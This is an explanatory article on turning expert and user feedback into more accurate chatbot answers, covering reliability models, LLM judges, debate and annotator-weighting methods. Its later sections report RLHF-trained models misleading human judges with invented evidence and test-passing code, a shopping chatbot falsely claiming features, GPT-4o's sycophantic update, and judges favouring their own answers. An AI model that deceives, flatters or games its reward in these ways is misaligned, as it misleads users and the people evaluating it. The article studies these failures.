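
### Choices between two answers

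For choices between answers, the usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

In the Bradley-Terry model, if answer *A* scores one point higher than answer *B*, raters choose *A* 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a standard basis for reward models.

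This version assumes that every rater is equally reliable. An extension adds a reliability parameter, γ, for each rater:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(γᵢ(r_a − r_b))

With the same one-point difference in score, a rater whose γ is 2 chooses the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one whose γ is 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. A rater with a γ of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative γ usually chooses the lower-scoring answer. Doubling every γ and halving every score does not change the predictions, so developers have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average γ to 1.

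Three votes are too few to estimate a person's own γ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead predicts reliability from traits such as age, education and familiarity with LLMs. Its method alternates between updating the scores and updating the effects of these traits, much as Dawid and Skene's alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the raters' error tables.

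Liu and colleagues applied this to 42,306 comparisons based on ratings from 1,500 people. Relative to baseline groups, estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with LLMs. Fluency in English added only 0.009. These figures measure how consistently a group's choices follow the shared scores, not how often its members are right. A group with different standards would look unreliable, and a pharmacist would get the same reliability as an accountant with the same traits.

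The paper's main contribution is a way to calculate confidence intervals for the scores. Two answers are considered tied if the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. In simulations with known parameters, the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then compared answers from two small models. In one example, the models' film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the reviews were tied. But the lower-scoring review named Will Smith as the star of *Alita: Battle Angel*, a film he isn't in, and gave his character the name of the film's producer, James Cameron.

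The other example was a request for a Bloody Mary recipe. The winning answer led by 1.546 points, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708, although its recipe used tequila instead of vodka. The losing answer listed vodka but then continued with unrelated messages. The intervals measure how precisely the model estimated a preference, which may have little to do with the accuracy of the answers.

Lower bounds on scores are still useful for avoiding answers whose high scores rest on little data. When choosing the best of many candidate answers, Liu and colleagues tried picking the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. This improved the results in 17 of 20 comparisons, though another reward model, not a person, scored the results.

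### Is disagreement an error or information?

The methods so far mostly assume that there is one right verdict or one shared set of scores, and that departures from it are errors. That assumption doesn't fit every disagreement. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies, for example, had incompatible but defensible views of what a good reply should do.

Zhou and colleagues try to separate disagreement among people who know what they want but have different priorities from disagreement that arises because people are unsure. Their reward model has several scoring components, each of which scores an answer and estimates its own uncertainty. The more uncertain a component is, the closer its prediction for a comparison moves to 50%, and the less it learns from that comparison. A second stage sets how much each component counts for a given request.

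On a test set where people had rated answers on several qualities, this model predicted which answer they had rated more correct 78% of the time, compared with 67% for a model with a single score. It did slightly worse than the single-score model on helpfulness, at 77% against 78%. Unlike the single-score model, it also had information about the context of each comparison. A rival method with the same kind of information reached 71% on correctness, so that information probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

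Coyne argues that the right way to treat disagreement among raters depends on whether their role is to extend the developer's judgment, provide evidence or exercise authority.

| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Whether the tone should be excited or neutral | Treat it as noise and use one label |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | Usually use one label |
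| Evidence about a community's views | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable | Keep the share of people on each side |
| Authority | Whether to take a stance on who won the 2020 US election | Choose a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Problems arise when a developer mixes these roles. For example, it might recruit raters to represent the public and then remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne calls this self-defeat, because the removals undermine the reason for recruiting raters. The developer could also present its own choices as the public's and so appear to share responsibility for harm it alone caused.

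Coyne considers a single label defensible for facts because of Condorcet's reasoning. But a single label discards the difference between a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote. An estimated probability keeps that difference and shows which answers need checking. Dissent can also reveal something the majority has missed, such as the old papers that settled some disputes over Humanity's Last Exam. Coyne makes a related point that people in a particular situation may notice harm that outsiders don't.

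The same votes can therefore call for different treatment. Suppose a pharmacist and ten users judge a reply about a medicine, and eight users approve it while two users and the pharmacist reject it. If they were judging whether the public would find the tone acceptable, the developer could record that eight of the 11 raters (73%) approved.

If the raters were judging whether the dose was safe, and the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and each user 60%, the approvals have a total weight of 3.24 and the rejections 3.01. Assuming independent errors and even odds beforehand, the probability that the dose is safe is only 56%, and it is probably lower if several users trusted the same website. The developer should therefore look up the dose before using the reply for training.

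## Language models as judges and as help for human judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have a language model judge the answers or help people judge them. Either approach can save a lot of work, but developers still need some human verdicts to check whether the model's judgments are accurate.

### Building and checking a judge

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with instructions for judging. The developer gives it the question, the answer and often a rubric or reference answer, then asks for a verdict in a format that software can read. Philipp and colleagues told their LLM judges to act as expert medical evaluators, gave them the same definitions of "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain" that they gave their physicians, and asked them to assess each answer independently. When a judge compares two answers, the order can affect its choice,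 so Szymanski and colleagues randomised it.

Developers validate a language model judge by having people judge some of the same answers and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. The judge's accuracy then means its agreement with those particular people. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) checked a judge of helpfulness against volunteers who were not required to have expertise. On engineering questions, the judge agreed with the volunteers between 62% and 78% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on average. This supports using the judge to predict which answers lay people find helpful, but an engineer might still reject those answers as wrong.

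The choice of human judges also determines how much each quality of an answer counts. LLM judges weigh these qualities differently too. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 LLM judges split 8 to 11 over which of two replies about home workouts was better, although all 19 judged the same reply to be more specific.

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another isn't necessarily a better judge than they are. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared the two research reports in each of ten pairs. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If 70% of experts would favour the same report in each pair, two experts would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. The LLM judge's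 68% may therefore mean only that its choices were close to typical expert opinion.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay users. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered 25 questions about dietetics and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4 chose the better answer to each. Ten experts and ten lay users for each field also chose between the answers. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with each group about which answer was better overall.

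| Group | Ordinary instructions | Told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Lay users, dietetics | 80% | 76% |
| Clinical psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% |

The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, more often than they agreed with the judge. The written explanations suggest some reasons. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted plain answers that would not overwhelm a client. It also failed to flag advice that the experts considered harmful. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a few nonspecific symptoms.

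Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of lay users because developers train models mostly on lay users' preferences. This is plausible, but they did not compare model judges with different training.

The effect of the expert instruction is uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 4, as it would be if the judge gave one verdict on each of 25 questions. If so, the instruction changed the net result by only one question for each group. The gap between experts and lay users is better supported, at four or five questions in each field, but it still comes from few questions and a judge that is long out of date.

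Later studies have mostly compared judges with experts alone, so they don't show whether newer judges are still closer to lay users. Some found much better agreement with experts. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a rubric. GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.605, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The judge had to recognise whether an answer contained something an expert had already identified as important, which requires less expertise than deciding what is important.

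The type of rating may matter in mental health too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that one earlier judge agreed poorly with people because it used a 10-point scale and broad criteria not specific to any condition. That paper evaluated replies to users with psychosis, and its best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, according to *aipsy-judge* (2026).

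Agreement was lower in a legal test. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between most of its language model judges and a legal expert who assessed explanations of court decisions. The test used 30 documents, too few to make even that result reliable.

### Judges and physicians in Germany

Philipp and colleagues had nine models judge 19,000 short answers to German medical questions. Five of those models had also written the answers. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge and agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.694.

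A majority verdict is easier to agree with than one person's, because some individual errors cancel out. The physicians' average kappa with one another, 0.612, therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than a physician. For a fairer comparison, the researchers measured each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash was about as close to the consensus as a typical physician, but its confidence interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be noticeably worse. The two smallest models reached only 0.327 and 0.444.

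Other studies don't always make this adjustment. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 82% of human agreement on a design task, up from 67% for GPT-5.4. It calculated these percentages by dividing each model's kappa with the majority by 0.724, the average kappa between pairs of experts. An individual expert would probably agree with the majority more than with another expert, so both models were further behind the experts than the percentages suggest.

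Philipp and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers. They compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of models from other families on the same answers. Four of the five models approved their own answers more often than the other models did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while the fifth approved its own 4.4 points less often. These differences may not reflect self-favouring alone, because a model that is lenient towards all answers would also approve its own more often.

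A bias of this size can change a ranking, whatever its cause. The physicians judged 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct and 56.6% of GPT-5 Nano's. A judge that added 10 percentage points only to GPT-5 Nano's score would rank it above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The language model judges also rarely abstained from judging an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, and five other models abstained at most 0.51% of the time. The two smallest models abstained more, but not consistently more on harder questions. A good judge may need to abstain less than a physician, but a developer can't use these models' abstentions to decide which answers to send to a specialist.

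Combining several judges does not reliably solve these problems. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median of the marks given by three models from different developers, because some judges are stricter than others. It cites a study in which pooling three models improved agreement with examiners by up to 0.15 on a weighted kappa. But Philipp and colleagues' best panel scored 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. A jury in the psychosis study scored 0.74, slightly less than its best member did alone. *aipsy-judge* argues that scores should not be averaged when one judge is an outlier on the most dangerous replies.

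### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Language model judges did worse at predicting researchers' choices between long scientific answers. Zhao and colleagues built a test called SciArena-Eval from 2,000 SciArena votes, 500 from each of four broad disciplines, leaving out ties. They asked models to pick the answer the researcher had preferred. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 63.2% with extensive reasoning and 60.6% with less, and the weakest model reached 57.5%.

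Personal taste can't fully explain the model judges' shortfall, because researchers matched one another's votes 82% of the time. The researchers may have known the literature better than the models or cared about different qualities. SciArena-Eval records only votes, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The judges are also older models, so newer ones may do better.

### Carrying expert ratings to new material

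A developer with few expert ratings in one area may be able to use ratings from another. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* tested this on recordings of students practising conversations, not on chatbot answers. Medical students discussed tick bites in 57 sessions and vaccination in 53, and trainee teachers talked to simulated parents in 85.

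Four small LLM judges read each transcript and scored specific skills, such as paraphrasing and structuring a conversation. A separate statistical model then learned to predict the experts' overall ratings from these scores and from features of voice and facial expression. The researchers trained this model on two collections and tested it on the third. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.533 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.420 when they trained it on other sessions from the same collection.

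Much of that advantage came from having more training data and from how the researchers calculated the correlation. When they tested both versions on the same small groups of sessions, the gap shrank from 0.113 to 0.065. It fell to 0.006 when they used only the LLM judges' scores. Ratings from other collections were therefore about as useful as local ones, so they are still valuable to a programme that has no local ratings.

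The choice of criteria made a clearer difference. When one judge scored skills from the experts' rating forms instead of general qualities such as clarity, its correlation rose from 0.321 to 0.418. Experts can therefore help by defining a judge's criteria, even if they can't rate many examples.

The predictions were better for ranking sessions than for grading them. Sessions that experts rated 2 out of 5 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 received 3.94. A teacher could use the predictions to choose which students to help first, but not as grades. All three collections came from one university and used similar criteria, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

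### Helping people check facts

A model can also help a person judge an answer, for example by pointing out possible errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which writes critiques of computer code, beat people working alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT by itself. A model that finds more real errors may also report more false ones, so the person has to check the critique as well as the answer.

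Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking. Their model divided a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies and used the most common verdict. They measured confidence by the share of runs that gave this verdict, so the model didn't have to estimate its own uncertainty.

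The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of human raters was correct for 80.6%. The raters came from an online platform and had no particular skill in checking facts. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

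The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the model's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other format produced a significant improvement. Raters who saw these quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when the model's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help, but the quotations did not measurably reduce accuracy when the verdict was wrong.

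Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right (84% to 86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This fits what Kim and colleagues found about sources and explanations.

In a larger experiment, combining the model's confident verdicts with the verdicts of raters who saw quotations brought accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. When Jain and colleagues later tested more practised raters, the combined accuracy reached 90.3% when the raters had no help. Quotations no longer improved these raters' accuracy, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

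### Debates between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters of debate hope that false claims will be harder to defend when an opponent can challenge them. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is correct about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to a single adviser. People who began with the right answer kept it in only 49% of the sessions where the adviser argued against it.

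The single adviser did badly partly because it was often wrong. Based on the published results, people were correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would help people more than the debates did. Debate is therefore most useful when a developer has little reason to trust any one model's answer.

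Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on less familiar scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while a single adviser did not improve it. Small groups did better when they voted after reading a debate, and accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when more confident votes counted more. Discussing the question together did not improve accuracy further.

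After reading a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Even before reading a debate, both models were far more accurate than people were after reading one. On questions like these, a developer would get better labels by asking a capable model directly than by having people judge debates, unless the developer had reason to think the model was mistaken or dishonest.

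Debate may help mainly by giving people information they lack. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help when they had no such advantage. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checkers could search the web themselves, which may be why a short debate did not help them.

These debate and fact-checking experiments did not test specialists judging answers in their own field. Hwang and colleagues found that experts switched to an LLM judge's verdict more often when the topic was further from their own research, which gives some reason for caution. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on a model's advice less when they were asked to decide before seeing it. Recording that first decision also gives the developer an independent human verdict to check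 an LLM judge against.

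## Using the feedback to make answers more accurate

Developers can use a verdict on an answer to correct a document that the chatbot reads, have a model revise the answer immediately, fine-tune the model on approved answers, or train a reward model. These methods differ in how soon they take effect and how many other answers a mistaken verdict affects.

### Four routes into the system

A pharmacist might wrongly mark a correct maximum dose in a chatbot's answer as too high. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering, so the developer might lower the dose in one of those documents. Once the search covers the edited version, the chatbot can give the wrong dose to anyone who asks about that drug, but the developer can fix this by restoring the old text.

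If a model instead rewrites the answer using the pharmacist's comment, this takes seconds. The mistake affects only that answer, unless the developer trains on the answer later.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with approved answers. If an approved answer gives the wrong dose, that error influences the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody can look up the dose in the parameters and delete it, and it may affect answers to related questions. Correcting it usually takes more training.

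If the pharmacist's verdict helps train a reward model, one mistake among thousands of verdicts usually has little effect. But if many raters make the same mistake, the reward model can learn it as a rule and apply it to every answer it scores. The language model then learns to produce answers that fit the rule.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new training. When one went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, in one night. Restoring the previous model took about 24 hours.

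### Learning whom to trust during training

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every label as equally reliable. A developer can first combine the labels using Dawid and Skene's method, but training then can't correct any errors in the combined labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the model's parameters and each annotator's expertise together.

Their method, REALM, needs only the question, the label and the identity of the annotator who gave it. The label must come from a fixed list of K options. Each annotator i has an expertise value, β, between 0 and 1, and REALM assumes that

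P(annotator i gives label y) = βᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

This treats the annotator as giving the model's answer with probability β and otherwise guessing at random. Training minimises the following loss, which makes the observed labels as probable as possible:

loss = −Σ log[βᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K]

For each label, training works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and gives each option a probability.
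2. REALM uses the formula to calculate how probable the annotator's label was.
3. It adjusts the model to make that label more probable.
4. It raises the annotator's expertise if the model considered the label more likely than a random guess, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose there are four options and an annotator picks one that the model gives a probability of 10%. A random guess would pick it 25% of the time, so the annotator's estimated expertise falls. The label changes the model more if the annotator's current estimated expertise, β, is higher. Its strength relative to ordinary fine-tuning is βP / (βP + (1 − β)/K), where P is the model's probability for the label and K is the number of options. For this label, the relative strength is 0.09 / 0.115, or 78%, if the annotator is trusted (β = 0.9), and 0.01 / 0.235, or 4%, if the annotator is distrusted (β = 0.1).

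Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four sets of short texts that people had classified, for example by whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. The table shows the percentage of test items that a model with 250 million parameters classified correctly. The last column is for a model trained on the correct labels.

| Task | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Correct labels |
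|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Toxic comments | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

On the first three tasks, REALM beat majority vote by 2.6 to 8.6 points and the best alternative by 0.7 to 2.3. It helped more when each text had only one label, which makes voting impossible. In that setting, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 to 7.7 points across two model sizes.

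The researchers used real annotators but selected only those who agreed most or least often with the correct labels. This makes good and bad annotators easier to tell apart than in an ordinary group. On the emotions task, where all the annotators were trained and similarly reliable, REALM made almost no difference.

The researchers also simulated annotators for five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The largest gain was 50 points, on questions with two options. However, two of the three simulated annotators in that test were right only 10% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to prefer wrong answers.

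In another simulation, three annotators labelled every biomedical question. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, like a specialist outvoted by two poor raters. The model reached 60.8% accuracy with REALM, 28.5% with majority vote and 18.6% with Dawid and Skene's method. But the simulated annotators made their errors independently. If many real raters shared a misconception, the model could learn it and then raise its estimate of the expertise of everyone who held it.

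REALM can use verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not a rewritten paragraph. One version learns a separate expertise value for each task, so it could give a cardiologist's verdicts more weight on heart failure than on eczema. The largest model in the experiments had 780 million parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, so the gains may not carry over to them.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

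A developer can also save expert time by asking people to label only the cases that a model probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair. They then trained a reward model on these choices and looked for pairs where it scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, or nearly as high. GPT-4o's choices in these pairs are more likely to be mistakes because they don't fit the pattern of its other choices.

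People labelled some of these pairs, and the method automatically reversed the choices that the reward model contradicted most strongly. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the choices that looked most reliable, and repeated the process. They counted each human label several times so that the far more numerous GPT-4o labels would not outweigh the human ones.

On a set of conversations, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with 7% of the pairs labelled. Repeating the process without human labels brought almost no improvement. On the conversations, each human label raised agreement about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair did.

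These figures measure agreement with preferences, so they don't show that the chosen answers were more accurate. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is better evidence because it measured accuracy. It found a small gain from sending people only the sentences the model was unsure about.

The method can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers an outdated dose, the reward model learns that preference, and the affected pairs look reliable. In the last step, the reward model relabels the whole dataset, which spreads the mistake further. Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those that look most reliable, to confirm that GPT-4o broadly understands the task. A developer concerned with correctness would need specialists to check a larger, random sample.

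### Turning experts' marks into revisions

Experts can also mark exactly where an answer goes wrong. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces HaluQuestQA, a dataset built from 698 questions on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with a human answer and one from GPT-4. People who had degrees or were studying for them in seven fields, from physics to law, marked about 1,800 faulty passages and explained what was wrong.

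The experts often found that answers left out important information. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 13B, to mark each sentence as complete or incomplete and identify what was missing. A second model then used this feedback to rewrite the answer, so no expert had to review new answers.

The feedback model's marks exactly matched the experts' in 37% of cases, compared with 24% before fine-tuning. The model invented web references in about 20% of test samples. The researchers halved that rate by generating 20 sets of comments for each answer and keeping the set most consistent with the others.

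Sachdeva and colleagues measured the effect of the revisions with TIGERScore, a language model trained to find errors. The table shows the percentage of answers in which it found at least one error, for HaluQuestQA and two other sets of questions.

| Questions | Original answer | Told only to improve it | Told to make it more complete and accurate | Given specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
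| HaluQuestQA | 19.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ASQA | 34.8 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| ELI5 | 22.9 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from simply asking the model to revise its answers. Specific feedback reduced errors by only about two more points on ASQA and ELI5. On HaluQuestQA, the percentages are consistent with a test in which the model revised 51 answers three times each. If so, the difference between 1.3% and 0.7% is a single revised answer.

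Three people also compared the revised answers with the originals and preferred the revisions 84% of the time on average. On ASQA, they preferred the revision 60% of the time, although they judged the two answers equally complete 82% of the time. The experts did not count the remaining factual errors, so the evidence that this method improves accuracy comes from TIGERScore.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

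Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice with RLHF, once using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

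People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes each and could run the code. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could count how many wrong answers people approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
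|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The readers seemed to try just as hard, since they used the full three minutes both times. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

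Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the reward measured rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the text. Neither the model nor its grader usually had enough information to determine the right answer, so training rewarded little except persuasive writing.

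Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the full texts. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full texts.

They did not repeat the human judgments, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a smaller flaw that could still have affected the results.

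Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that such cuts are common in popular training software, and said they withheld the text from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources. The original paper mentioned neither decision.

The experiment still shows that people approved more wrong answers from these models after training. It is weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, because the model and its grader lacked information that a careful developer would provide. But many real raters also judge answers without reading the sources, as most participants in Kim and colleagues' study did, so a developer who relies on them may reproduce part of the problem even if the code has no bugs.

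### Feedback after the outcome

Another possible remedy is to ask for feedback only after the rater has seen what the advice led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a simulated shopping chatbot. A customer asks about three products, can't see their specifications, and then buys one or none. The researchers scored satisfaction separately from how good the purchase was:

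- −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed
- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

For example, paying $1,250 when a suitable product cost $1,000 would give a purchase score of 0.8. When the rater gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the average purchase score fell below zero. In one case, the trained model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and purchase scores both rose.

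A language model simulated the customer and generated the feedback during training, but the method also did better in a later study with people. The simulated outcomes have to be realistic. If the simulator failed to account for bromide's toxicity, it might predict that someone who replaced table salt with bromide would stay healthy, and training would reward the bad advice.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On political questions, vague wording that avoids a clear claim became about 9.8% more common, and unverified claims became about 4.2% more common.

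### The ChatGPT rollback

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. It made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data skews the reward, which then changes the model's behaviour.

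OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from a version trained without the thumbs data. The thumbs data probably contributed, but how much is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

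Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The user trial partly measured thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that the update had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well in it.

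OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems such as hallucination and deception even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may reduce flattery, but people can be satisfied with bad advice for a long time, as the bromide case shows.

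### Testing whether the feedback helped

A developer can find out whether feedback improved accuracy by testing the model before and after training with questions that weren't used in training. Reworded copies of training questions don't count as new. If the training data included a correction about bromide, another question about bromide tests only whether the model learned that fact, while a question about a different toxic substitute tests whether it learned something more general. The developer should include both kinds of question and report the results separately.

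The experts who judge the test answers should not be the ones who supplied the feedback. If the pharmacist whose feedback gave the wrong maximum dose judged both versions, they would count the new model's mistake as an improvement. The judges also need sources, enough time and a way to record that they can't tell whether an answer is correct. They should see the two versions' answers in random order, without labels.

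Experts should score the answers for correctness, and users should score them separately for satisfaction. The developer should also measure what share of each model version's wrong answers users accept. If that share rises, the model has become more persuasive when it is wrong, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

The comparison should include a third version that received the same amount of training without the new feedback. Otherwise, the developer may credit the feedback with gains that any further training would have produced. The HaluQuestQA results could mislead in the same way, because most of the improvement came from asking for a revision and not from the experts' marks.

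The test also has to be large enough. Suppose that on 500 questions, the new model corrects 40 of the old model's errors but misses 20 questions the old one got right. The net gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7. With 125 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −2 to 10, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model had improved.

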